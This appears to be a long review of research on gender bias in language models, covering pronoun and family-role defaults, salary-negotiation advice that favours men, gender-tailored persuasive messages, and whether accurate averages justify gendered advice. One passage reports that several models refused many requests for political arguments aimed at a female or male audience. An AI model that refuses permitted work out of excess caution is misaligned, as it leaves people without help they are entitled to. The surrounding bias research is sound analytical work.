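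Models also assume gender when they rewrite text. In *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or comedy. When a text called its main character "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she", usually "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For jobs with no strong stereotype, "he" was more common. The models sometimes gave the writer a gender too, treating people who mentioned hunting or a visit to the barber as men.

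Kotek concludes that developers' corrections are too narrow. They work for jobs and explicit pronouns, which the standard bias tests cover, and fail for titles such as "Mrs." and family words such as "husband". This conclusion fits the results, but they come from only two models, both tested in April 2025.

### Homes and families

There is much less research on family roles than on jobs. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often a model refers to the parent who stays home with a sick child as the mother or the father when the prompt gives neither parent's gender.

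Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) did the closest study, *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does 12 jobs and 10 domestic activities, including playing with children, caring for elderly relatives and buying groceries. They then asked eight models the same question. Separately, they asked the models to write scripts and other media about "a person" doing each job or activity, and recorded the main character's gender.

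The models roughly agreed with the survey when asked directly, but they assumed men more often in the scripts. Across the 22 roles, the male share rose from 44% in the five general-purpose models' direct answers to 66% in their scripts, where it exceeded the survey's figure in 19 roles. The largest shifts were in service and care work that people associate with women. The male share for cooks rose from 16% to 79%, although this result is less reliable than the others because the Yoruba translation confused cooks with police officers.

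A model can report that women do most of the caring and still write a film about a man who does it, which complicates the idea that models simply associate women with the home. The results also varied with the language of the prompt. Outside the United States, English prompts produced only small shifts, while Hindi and Yoruba prompts produced shifts four to six times as large and Hausa prompts produced none. The researchers ran the script prompts at a temperature of 0.3, which raises a 60% chance of a man to 79%. This could have inflated the male share in the scripts, but it wouldn't turn a female majority into a male one.

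UlizaLlama3, a Kenyan model, was the only one that shifted towards assuming people were women. The shift was only borderline significant, but an obvious explanation is that its developers had trained it further on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers.

The domestic stereotype is easier to find when the prompt says that someone is a woman. In *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), which covers South Asian identities, models wrote to-do lists that tied Hindu and Muslim women to words such as "chore" and "housewife", but tied men only weakly to earning money. In the Czech custody audit, *Gender Bias in LLMs*, models gave a mother more parenting time on average than an unnamed parent with the same risk factor, so they don't seem to have treated the unnamed parent as a mother.

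The six models in *SPAGBias* (2026) associated kitchens and children's rooms with women, and garages and yards with men. But only one of the six significantly associated private spaces in general with women, so it would be too broad to say that these models associate women with the home. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found a similar split in chores, with image generators mostly showing women cleaning and men taking out the rubbish.

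Models may also assume that a couple consists of a man and a woman. In one of the texts that Kotek and colleagues used for *ProText*, Eli Thompson has cooked dinner for "the husband". In GPT-4o's version, Eli finishes dinner as "her husband" gets home. The researchers attribute the change to this assumption about couples. The cooking may also have led the model to treat Eli as a woman, and a single example isn't enough to separate the two causes.

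### Why one model can lean both ways

Both 2025 story studies tested GPT-4o mini. It made most characters women when Chen and colleagues asked for characters with assigned jobs, but it had the strongest male lean of the five models when Masoudian and colleagues asked for a plain children's story. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain the conflict between the studies.

The studies differed in what the model had to write and what the researchers measured. A request for a full name nearly forces the model to choose a gender, and a model that often reuses a few women's names would fill its stories with women whatever it had learned about the job. In the animal stories, the model could avoid that choice by writing "it". Chen and colleagues recorded one name per story, whereas Masoudian and colleagues counted gendered words for every character, including the hero's father and the king.

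Developers have also had more reason to correct gender stereotypes in some tasks than in others. Tests of job stereotypes have been standard for years, and a company that trained its model to write about female engineers could easily have made it do so too often. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected that no developer had thought to correct gender stereotypes about them.

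The prompt also affects which part of the training text the model imitates. The model may imitate a survey or an encyclopedia when asked who usually cooks, and film scripts when asked to write one. Kazemi and colleagues cite research finding that about 75% of film and television characters are men. They attribute their disagreement with Chen and colleagues to differences in the roles, nationalities and languages studied, and to the use of names in one study and pronouns in others.

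All of these explanations are plausible, and none of the studies distinguishes between them. Researchers could easily narrow them down by giving one model the same job many times and asking for a name in only half the prompts. If the surplus of women disappeared when no name was requested, the models' choice of names would be the likely cause.

### Whether neutral wording solves the problem

Finkley and colleagues argue that avoiding gender as a remedy for stereotyping can make it worse. They suspect that developers taught the models to prefer neutral wording, and that this removed the feminine characters but left many of the masculine ones.

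In the paper's own results, neutral wording doesn't reliably cause the imbalance between masculine and feminine, and it doesn't correct it. OLMo 3 and Mistral Medium used neutral wording most often. Among the animals they did gender, OLMo 3 had the highest feminine share of any model and Mistral Medium had the lowest. GPT-5.1 used neutral wording least often, and its gendered animals were also almost all masculine.

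Readers may also assume an animal is male when a story doesn't state its gender. The animal in the river story had no stated gender, and when the people who finished the story chose one, they chose masculine three times out of four. A child who hears a story about "the bear" could easily do the same, though the study didn't test how readers picture a neutral character.

When Kazemi and colleagues told eight models to represent genders evenly, or not to default to a male protagonist, seven overshot towards women. The instruction to represent genders evenly lowered the correlation between GPT-5.1's scripts and the local survey from 0.45 to −0.22, so the model tended to give women the roles that people associate with men. Telling the models to match the real demographics avoided the overshoot but didn't reliably improve the match.

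Declining to guess works better when the task doesn't require a gender. A model can explain mutual funds without inferring the user's gender, and *DAIQ* shows that many models will decline to guess when "Unknown" is an option.

A plan for a family is harder, because somebody has to stay with the child. A reply to the parent of the feverish four-year-old could say "your partner" throughout and still have the writer stay home. This is a default about users, not gender, if the model does it to every writer. But if it does so more often when the message sounds like a mother's, it has a gender default that counting pronouns would miss.

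## Career advice that differs for women and men

A single gender cue can change the advice a model gives about a job, even when the question has nothing to do with gender. Researchers have studied this most closely in salary negotiation, where the advice includes a number they can compare. Born and colleagues published the most detailed recent test in October 2026, with one study using realistic, open-ended questions and another using tighter controls.

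### The same candidate as a woman and as a man

For the first study, Born and colleagues modelled their prompts on real ones from experienced professionals who had used an AI negotiation coach in executive courses at two American universities. In each prompt, a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant, aged 35 or 45, stated that they were a woman or a man. The prompts were otherwise identical. The researchers sent 6,000 of them and recorded the recommended salary and every other term each reply suggested negotiating.

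Men received higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of job and age, by $2,408 on average. Standard benefits such as health insurance came up about equally often for women and men, but less standard terms were split unevenly. Women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave. Men received 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options or other equity. A term with a lopsided split could still have been rare, since these percentages only show how its mentions were divided between women and men.

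The second study was *preregistered*, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This time only a first name and matching pronouns signalled gender. The researchers queried four models 20,000 times each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model recommended a target salary and a salary range, and ranked 25 negotiable terms by importance.

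All four models recommended higher targets for men and gave them wider ranges to negotiate within. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges, for example, spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women.

The rankings also differed, and Born and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that a term tended to rank higher for women, and below 1, higher for men. To make the ratios easier to interpret, the last column of the table below gives the share of women for whom a term would reach some high position, such as the top five, if it did so for 50% of men.

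| Term | Odds ratio | Women, if 50% of men |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Ten terms ranked significantly higher for women and fourteen for men. Only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. However, with 80,000 queries, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the ratios matters more than the number of significant terms. Born and colleagues call many of the individual effects modest.

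To test whether the differences followed traditional roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). They then compared each term's rating with how much higher the models ranked it in importance for men than for women. The correlation was −0.71, so the more people associated a term with caregiving, the lower it tended to rank for men relative to women. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 terms (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), but the relationship appeared in all four models.

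Because the prompts gave no family details or preferences, the rankings reflect the roles that models associate with women and men by default. The rankings don't show why. A model might infer that a woman has children and then recommend parental leave, or it might produce the same ranking because its training text associates women with parental leave.

### Why the average salary gap is misleading

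The salary gap in the second study averaged $5,820 across all four models. Born and colleagues advise against relying on this average because it depends on how much weight each model gets, and the gap was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Each model answered the same number of queries, so the pooled figure should be close to a simple average of the four gaps, which must then add up to about $23,280. The gaps for the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 average about $2,500. Since Llama had the smallest gap, neither of the other two can exceed about $4,200. The pooled figure is therefore well above the gap for three of the models and far below the gap for the fourth, so it doesn't describe the advice that a user of any of them would have received.

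Born and colleagues' results can't show what career advice AI users in general receive, because that would require weighting each model by how many people ask it for such advice. The models also change often, and the paper presents its results as a description of particular versions, not a ranking of companies.

The results may also not apply outside the United States, because the prompts were in English and about American jobs, and Americans rated the terms. Parental leave, for example, may mean something different in a country where the law guarantees it. The second study used only names that Americans tend to associate with White people. Neither study included a version that gave no gender, so it is unclear whether the gender cue lowered the women's figures or raised the men's.

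### How the gap depends on the question

An older audit did include prompts that gave no gender. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of ChatGPT with 98,800 prompts each. In the prompts, a recent graduate with a job offer from Google asked what salary figure to open negotiations with, and either gave their pronouns as "she/her", "he/his" or "they/them" or didn't mention pronouns.

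GPT-4 Turbo recommended $1,324 more on average to men than to women, and GPT-4o recommended $809 more. Graduates who gave no pronouns got the lowest figures from both models, although the figures for women were not significantly higher. In this test, the models seem to have raised their recommendations for men rather than lowered them for women. But graduates who used "they/them" did at least as well as men, so stating any pronouns may itself have affected the answer.

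The gap also depended on whether the employee or the employer was asking. When a hiring manager asked the same two models what to offer, neither gave significantly different figures for "he" and "she". The advice differed much more between employees and employers than it did by gender. GPT-4 Turbo told employees to ask for $22,907 more than it told employers to offer.

Information about the candidate can also shrink the gap. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) compared the salaries that models recommended for candidates with different names. Llama 3's recommendations for women's and men's names differed by an average of 3.75% without a biography and 1.17% with one. For GPT-3.5, the average difference fell from 1.13% to 0.73%. These averages count differences in either direction, including jobs for which the models recommended higher salaries for women.

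Giving a model a number may reduce gender gaps in its advice more than giving it a description. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models for advice about another person, such as how much to offer someone for a used car or what salary to offer a new hire. They combined 42 prompts with 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times. When the prompt gave no details about the item, GPT-4 suggested offering women less than men for a bicycle, a car or a house. Describing the item had inconsistent effects and reversed the gender gap for houses. When the prompt included an estimated value, such as a guide price of $15,000 for the car, the offers to women and men became virtually identical.

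This suggests that models rely on a name most when they have little other information, much as the American schools called mothers less automatically once they knew that the father was available. It also suggests that including a pay figure in salary questions could help, though the choice of figure matters. Salinas and colleagues supplied the candidate's previous salary in their hiring prompts. If a woman's last employer underpaid her, using that figure would carry the underpayment into her next job. A published pay range would avoid this problem, but they didn't test one.

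Salinas and colleagues also found that names associated with Black women received the worst outcomes overall. Born and colleagues used White names, so the gaps they measured may be a poor guide to the advice other women receive.

These audits can't show whether the gap has grown over time. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), ChatGPT's salary estimates for women and men were almost equal, but an early LLaMA model's were not. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 tests used different jobs, gender cues and questions, any of which could explain their different results.

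### What a starting gap could cost

A small difference in starting salary can grow because employers usually give raises as percentages. Suppose two people start with salaries that differ by $G$ and both receive the same yearly raise $r$. The difference is $G$ in the first year, $G(1+r)$ in the second and $G(1+r)^2$ in the third. Over $n$ years, the total is

$$G + G(1+r) + \dots + G(1+r)^{n-1} = G\,\frac{(1+r)^n - 1}{r}$$

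With annual raises of 3%, a gap of $5,820 grows to about $13,700 in the thirtieth year and adds up to about $277,000 over 30 years. The next table applies the formula to the other gaps that Born and colleagues measured.

| Source of the gap | Starting gap | Total after 10 years | Total after 30 years | 30 years without raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | $1,594 | $18,000 | $76,000 | $48,000 |
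| First study | $2,408 | $28,000 | $115,000 | $72,000 |
| Four-model average | $5,820 | $67,000 | $277,000 | $175,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $15,915 | $182,000 | $757,000 | $477,000 |

If prices also rise by 3% a year, the raises only keep pace with inflation. The last column then gives the loss at first-year prices, which better measures what the person could have bought.

These totals assume that both candidates follow the advice and that the employer agrees to whatever they ask for, which probably won't always happen. A candidate who asks for $5,820 more may get $2,000 more, or nothing. The totals shrink in proportion to the pay gap, so if a quarter of the gap remains after negotiation, the loss based on the four-model average falls from $277,000 to about $69,000. The calculation also assumes that nobody changes jobs or renegotiates for 30 years. A new employer could remove the gap, or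 preserve it by basing an offer on the old salary.

The table is best read as an upper estimate of what each gap would cost if nothing else changed.

### Why the agenda may matter more than the salary

The suggested salary is the easiest part of the advice to check. A candidate can compare it with an advertised pay range or ask a colleague, and many employers review base salaries for gender gaps. Equity, remote work and relocation are harder to compare because managers often decide them case by case. Born and colleagues argue that a model sets the negotiation agenda when it recommends some of these terms and leaves out others.

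Suppose that a company pays everyone in a certain role $140,000 and won't change the figure. It would, however, give a new employee either two days a week at home or $10,000 a year in shares, if the person asked. Emma's chatbot puts remote work at the top of her list, and Daniel's puts equity at the top of his. Both get what they ask for. Their salaries are identical, so a review of base pay finds nothing wrong, but Daniel receives $10,000 a year more. (This example is invented.)

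Negotiation can still raise an opening salary figure that is too low, but it can't improve a term that neither side mentions. Some terms also have later benefits. Born and colleagues point out that client-facing work and a willingness to relocate can bring skills, contacts and promotions, and that equity can build wealth.

Emma may value two days at home more than $10,000, so she isn't necessarily worse off, and Daniel might have preferred the days at home too. A father whose chatbot ranks parental leave low may miss time with his child that his employer would have granted. The default can therefore leave women with less money and men with less time at home. Even if women and men want different things on average, the model has no information about what Emma or Daniel wants.

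The evidence on which terms models advise candidates to negotiate is less complete than the evidence on salaries. In the second study, the researchers supplied all 25 terms, so the models could not leave any off a woman's list. In the first study, where the models could omit terms, they mentioned equity more often to men and childcare support more often to women. Neither study recorded which terms candidates raised in a negotiation or what they got.

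### What the user cannot see

Emma has no obvious reason to doubt her list, since every item on it, including remote work, is a sensible thing to ask for. The problem appears only when someone compares her list with Daniel's, which she never sees. Born and colleagues contrast candidates, who see only the advice addressed to them, with employers, who usually have the records to compare their pay decisions for women and men.

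A woman asking for salary advice could repeat her question under a man's name, but one comparison would reveal little because answers vary from run to run. In the second study, the effect sizes for target salary ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the figures roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer for a man would be higher than one for a woman from the same model about 54% to 65% of the time. Even with the largest gap, the woman's figure would be higher in roughly a third of comparisons. A user would need dozens of repetitions to see the pattern, and someone preparing for a negotiation is unlikely to run that many.

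Users may not know that they have supplied a gender cue. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* that chatbots with a memory feature can draw on earlier conversations. Someone who asks about a salary today may have mentioned being a woman weeks ago. Their experiment used direct statements such as "I am a female" and did not test memory, so it only suggests how a remembered gender could affect the advice.

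Researchers asked four models for an opening salary figure for junior and senior jobs in Denver, changing the user's sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 400 comparisons between two kinds of user, 111 (27.8%) showed a significant difference. Only 40 of the 400 compared women with men, so the percentage doesn't measure gender bias alone. The largest contrasts came from descriptions that combined these traits. A "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

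### Why OpenAI found so few harmful stereotypes

OpenAI's study of its own chatbot, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), seems to contradict these results. It examined how ChatGPT's answers to the same request changed with the user's name. Because the analysis covered millions of real requests, the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. GPT-4o found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas for older models. The answers were of equally high quality for all the names.

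The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. OpenAI counted pairs of answers in which the stereotype was recognisable, while Born and colleagues measured shifts in the average, so a low rate in OpenAI's study is compatible with a clear gap in theirs. For example, if ChatGPT told Amanda to ask for $147,600 and John to ask for $150,000, someone reading the two answers side by side would probably not see a harmful stereotype, since both figures are reasonable and the difference could be chance. But if the same difference appeared on average over thousands of answers, Born and colleagues' method would show a gap of $2,400.

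The mix of requests also explains part of the difference, but not all of it. Most people who use a chatbot aren't negotiating a salary, and a user's name is unlikely to affect the answer to a question about a spreadsheet. But OpenAI's newer models stayed below 1% in every type of task it reported. The models also differ, as OpenAI tested its own from 2024 and earlier. And GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that it had also learned, although its ratings for gender agreed with those of human raters more than 90% of the time.

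A model can answer questions equally well across genders and still give women and men different advice. Sorokovikova and colleagues first told models that they were male or female and gave them exam questions in 18 subjects. Only 5 of 720 differences in accuracy were significant across all the pairs of identities they compared, which also covered ethnicity and migrant status. When the models graded a user's answer, they were sometimes more likely to accept it if the user was a woman, even when it was wrong. The salary questions produced differences much more often than the exam did.

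A model can be equally accurate for women and men and still give them different career advice. Developers train models to find the right answers to exam questions, but nobody can say whether $147,600 or $150,000 is the right opening salary figure. OpenAI warns that rare patterns could be harmful in the aggregate, and its researchers noticed differences in tone, complexity and detail that their count of harmful stereotypes did not include.

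### Messages to a female or a male colleague

Negotiating also involves writing to people, and the recipient's gender can affect the draft a model produces. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, gave 13 models 150 requests for persuasive messages, such as one asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts. Each request had two versions, with "female" or "male" inserted before the word for the recipient.

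In one example, Llama 3.3 wrote messages to persuade a brother and a sister to learn a language. In the brother's message, it called this a "game-changer" for careers and travel and mentioned gaining a skill. In the sister's, it offered "quality time together" and an exciting journey.

GPT-4o compared the two versions of each message on 19 features of persuasive style. Messages to women were more affectionate, polite and emotional and used more communal language, while messages to men were more direct, relied more on logic and used more agentic language. Pauli and colleagues found this general pattern in all 13 models.

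A message that opens with "Hey bro" reveals the recipient's gender, so a model judging the messages may rate it as more direct than it is. Pauli and colleagues had GPT-4o assess each pair in both orders, which prevents a preference for whichever message comes first but doesn't hide the gender. Still, readers can see the contrast between careers and quality time without any judge.

The researchers also asked for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many of these requests that the researchers left them out of that comparison. All three did write the everyday messages, in a style that differed by gender. Safeguards may therefore catch an explicit request for a political argument aimed at women but miss the same tailoring in a note to a colleague.

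A chatbot helping with a pay negotiation might write a draft that appeals to the relationship if the user says their manager is a woman, and one that lists results if the manager is a man. This may weaken the user's case for a raise, whatever the user's gender. The manager may also receive a stereotyped message. The study measured the drafts' style but not their success, so it is unknown which would persuade more managers.

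### When wording matters more than a name

The way a user writes can also act as a gender cue. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) of Johns Hopkins University tested features that earlier research has found more often in women's writing: hedges ("maybe", "I think"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), collective words ("we", "our") and expressive adjectives ("lovely"). They had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters twice, once with these features and once without them.

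The researchers sent both versions of the requests to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model. Requests with the features associated with women generally received simpler, less formal replies with shorter words. The differences were clearest for emails and job applications. The replies did not differ significantly in politeness or in a measure of how confident and authoritative they sounded.

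The models may have copied the user's style, but this is unlikely to account for all of the difference. Van Koevering and Field calculated how well the complexity of a request predicted the complexity of GPT-4's reply. The best measure of complexity explained 34% of the variation, and most explained far less. The formality of an email request explained under 4% of the variation in the formality of the reply.

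One of their examples suggests another partial explanation. When the prompt used the direct wording "compose an email", the model returned only the email. When it began "Let's compose an email together", the model said it would be happy to help before giving a draft. If such openings counted towards the scores, some of the difference comes from text the user would delete before sending the email.

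Simpler writing isn't always worse, since a short, readable email may suit a manager better than a formal one. But Field told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that a colleague who receives such a draft from a user will judge the user by it. When the researchers asked an AI to compare replies, it usually rated those to the requests without the features as more authoritative and competent, though this is only preliminary evidence of how people would judge them.

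Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name, which had almost no effect on the complexity or style of the replies. This is compatible with the salary results, because a name in a request for advice may change the salary figure or the order of priorities even if a name at the bottom of an email doesn't change its wording. The Johns Hopkins study also used older models than the other study.

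The lack of an effect from names makes it less certain that the models were responding to gender at all. Van Koevering and Field suggest that a model may treat wording as a proxy for gender, partly because wording and gender were easiest to detect in the same layer of the Llama model. But they also found that the model represented the two largely separately, and that wording had the same effect whichever name was present. It is at least as plausible that the models react to hedging and friendliness themselves, whatever the writer's gender.

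A man who writes "maybe we could draft this together" would get the simpler reply too, but women could be affected more often if they use these features more, and leaving out their names would not prevent it. The differences in real use are probably smaller than those in the experiment, because each rewritten request contained several features. In the real conversations the researchers examined, only about 5% of full sentences contained a hedge, and fewer than 1% contained a tag question.

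## Whether an accurate average justifies a gendered default

Ranking flexible hours higher for a woman than for a man may be a good guess on a model's part. About 87% of American nurses are women, so someone who pictures an unnamed nurse as a woman is usually right. Women also seem to value flexibility more than men on average. Banerjee, Bharati and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in preferences for flexible work hours*, advertised 320 jobs on a freelancing platform, varying only the flexibility and the pay. Both sexes preferred flexible hours, but women responded more strongly. A user who has told a chatbot almost nothing about herself still wants an answer, and advice that ignores her gender leaves out relevant information.

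Born and colleagues raise this objection to their own audit. It is a stronger defence of the order of the terms than of the salary figures, because some people prefer flexible hours but hardly anyone prefers less money for the same job. It also depends on models having learned the real averages, but their rankings of jobs match stereotypes slightly better than they match labour statistics. Even if the averages are exactly right, they may not justify the advice.

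### Who gets the wrong advice

Suppose that 60% of women and 45% of men want flexible hours above all, that everyone else wants higher pay, and that an adviser can recommend only one of the two. The table shows who gets the right advice among 100 women and 100 men. (The numbers are invented.)

| Advice | 60 women who want flexibility | 40 women who want pay | 45 men who want flexibility | 55 men who want pay | Right overall |
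|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility for women, pay for men | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 57.5% |
| Flexibility for everyone | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 52.5% |
| Pay for everyone | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | 47.5% |
| Ask each person first | Right | Right | Right | Right | Nearly 100% |

Advice based on gender is right five percentage points more often than recommending flexibility to everyone. Women gain nothing, since they all hear "flexibility" either way, and those who don't fit the stereotype still get the wrong advice. Among the men, the 55 who fit the stereotype now get the right advice, but the other 45 now get the wrong advice.

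Gender helps here only because the two percentages fall on either side of 50%. If 70% of women and 55% of men wanted flexibility, the gap would still be 15 points, but flexibility would be the better guess for both, so knowing someone's gender wouldn't improve the advice. Recommending flexibility to everyone would be right 62.5% of the time, and steering men towards pay would lower that to 57.5%.

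Advice usually comes as a ranked list, so a woman who wants pay will still find advice about it further down. This makes a wrong guess less harmful, but it also reduces the benefit of guessing. A chatbot can easily ask, "What matters most to you in this job?"

Asking people about themselves won't remove every difference between the advice women and men receive. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of their savings GPT-5.2 told people to put into shares. Two-thirds of the gender difference arose because women and men wrote different prompts, and one-third came from gender labels on identical prompts. Only that third is clearly a gender default, since the rest could reflect what people said about themselves.

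What people say about themselves can also put them at a disadvantage. *Gender Differences in Self-Promotion and Career Advice* (Megalokonomou, Silva-Goncalves and van Veldhuizen, 2026) reports an experiment in which women promoted themselves less than men, so advisers were 12 percentage points less likely to recommend the more ambitious of two tasks to them. A chatbot may therefore do better to ask users what they want than how good they think they are.

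### Why a good guess can still be unfair

Born and colleagues reply that advice based on gender alone is statistical discrimination even if the average is accurate. This can't be the whole argument, because nearly all advice relies on averages. For example, a chatbot that knows a user is 63 may reasonably mention pensions.

One wrong guess about a person does little harm if the next adviser guesses differently, but advisers who all guess by gender make the same mistake about the same people. Human advisers already do this. For *Informed Choices*, Gallen and Wasserman arranged for college students to ask 10,000 professionals about their careers, and randomly varied whether a professional heard from a woman or a man. The professionals raised work/life balance twice as often with women. Even when students asked about it specifically, the professionals gave men less information. The researchers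 conclude that this difference in information contributes to the gap between women's and men's career intentions.

An ambitious woman who asks a chatbot for advice may therefore have heard the same advice several times already, and a chatbot that shares the default behind it doesn't give her an independent second opinion.

### What people choose when they can't see the pay

The averages may depend on conditions that could change, such as whether employers state the pay. *Screening Women Out?* (Jalal, 2026) studied Pakistan's largest online job platform, where 55% of advertisements don't state a salary. Large firms paid more for similar jobs, but they were less likely to state the pay or offer flexibility. When an advertisement didn't state the pay, offering remote work was associated with 167% more applications from women and 67% more from men. Someone looking at those applications would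 conclude that women care far more about flexibility than men do.

Jalal then ran an experiment with 20,088 jobs at 8,906 firms, requiring some advertisements to state the salary and leaving it optional for others. Pay and flexibility at the large firms did not change, but requiring these firms to state the salary increased women's applications to them by 95% and men's by 59%. Remote work also lost much of its appeal to women.

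Jalal's explanation doesn't require anyone's tastes to change. In the model, a worker chooses the large firm if

$$\theta\,\Delta w - \kappa \geq \gamma\,\Delta a$$

Here $\theta\,\Delta w$ is the value of the firm's higher pay, $\kappa$ is a discount for not knowing that pay, and $\gamma\,\Delta a$ is the value of the flexibility the worker gives up. Suppose the extra pay is worth 10 points to a woman, not knowing the pay lowers that value by 4, and the flexibility she would give up is worth 8. She turns down the large firm when it hides the pay, because 10 − 4 is less than 8, but chooses it when it shows the pay, because 10 is more than 8. If more women than men are close to this margin, a small difference in tastes produces a large difference in applications.

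In a separate choice experiment, women were only 6.5 percentage points more likely than men to choose remote jobs. When the pay was hidden, women were 13 points less likely to choose an on-site job at a large firm than a similar remote job. Once they could see the large firm's pay, remote work no longer affected their choice. But the salaries shown were 10–20% above what the participants expected to earn, so flexibility might matter more at ordinary pay.

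Born and colleagues cite Jalal's study as evidence that gender differences shrink when people see the long-term cost in pay. The study supports a narrower claim, because Jalal revealed advertised salaries, not long-term costs. G²LM|LIC's *The Price of Flexibility* (2026), a policy brief on the study, also notes that the study covers only one platform in one country, and that employers and workers might behave differently if every advertisement had to show the pay.

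The study still exposes a weakness in the accuracy defence. A model that learned from such applications would recommend flexibility to women partly because earlier applicants didn't know what it cost them. The model would serve Emma better by telling both her and Daniel roughly how much pay they might give up for two days at home.

### How a stereotype can make itself true

A belief about a group can also be accurate because people act on it. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, proved this for a simplified labour market with two groups that start out identical. Workers decide whether to pay for training, which they need for a demanding job. Employers can't see who has trained, only each worker's group and an imperfect test result.

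Suppose half of trained workers pass the test and half get an unclear result, while three-quarters of untrained workers fail and a quarter get an unclear result. Employers promote everyone who passes and nobody who fails. They promote an unclear case only if there is at least a 75% chance that the worker has trained. The cost of training varies evenly across workers, from nothing up to the full value of a promotion. If training raises the chance of promotion by 60 percentage points, 60% of workers will therefore find it worthwhile. (These numbers are invented, and so is the application to gender.)

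| | Men, whom employers trust | Women, whom employers distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Employers promote unclear cases | Yes | No |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of promotion without training | 25% | 0% |
| Share who train | 75% | 50% |
| Trained share among unclear cases | 86% | 67% |

The employers' beliefs are correct, because more men than women have trained and the unclear cases meet the 75% threshold only for men. But the difference exists only because employers expected it. If they had trusted women as much as men, women would have trained at the same rate.

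No single employer can break this pattern, because workers choose whether to train before they know who will hire them. A chatbot that advises millions of people could have more influence than one employer, but nobody has shown that it has enough to sustain or break such a pattern. Coate and Loury found that requiring equal promotion rates can eliminate the stereotype, but in some conditions makes it worse. Employers may lower the standard for the group they distrust, which gives its members less reason to train.

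The proof shows that an accurate average can be a product of discrimination. It doesn't show that women's preference for flexibility arose this way.

### Reading a sentence and advising a person

The accuracy defence is much stronger for interpreting text. A commenter on the newsletter AI Snake Oil pointed out that if a woman lets go of a golf ball, we assume it falls, although she could be on a space station. People and machines have to make such assumptions to understand what they read. The commenter argued that an assumption becomes a problem when someone can't revise it or acts on it as if it were certain.

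A model that interprets "the nurse" as a woman can correct itself when the next sentence calls the nurse "he". When a model gives Emma advice, there are fewer chances to correct a wrong guess, because she can't see that the model guessed what she wanted.

Advising someone also requires a different kind of judgement from predicting what they will do. If a model could predict perfectly that Emma will ask for $5,000 less than Daniel, that would be a reason to suggest that she ask for more. Suggesting the lower figure would only help the prediction come true.

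### When ignoring gender makes an answer worse

A model that never used gender would sometimes be wrong. The American military draft, for instance, applies only to men. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness tests have neglected such cases. Of the 37 earlier sets of tests they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups the same.

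They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions about differences between groups, covering gender, race and religion among others. For half the questions, the right answer distinguishes between the groups, and for the other half it doesn't. They then calculated two scores:

$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{questions that call for a distinction}}$$

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{correct distinctions}}{\text{correct distinctions} + \text{distinctions where none was right}}$$

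Both scores are needed because a model could score well on difference awareness by drawing distinctions in nearly every case, or on contextual awareness by drawing very few. Suppose a model draws the right distinction in 700 of 1,000 cases that call for one, and a false one in 300 of 1,000 cases that don't. It scores 0.70 on both measures. If an instruction to avoid bias cuts these counts to 300 and 50, its difference awareness falls to 0.30, but its contextual awareness rises to 0.86 because 300 of the 350 distinctions it still draws are right.

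Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. For example, a model would correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but deny it when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to draw more distinctions where none was right.

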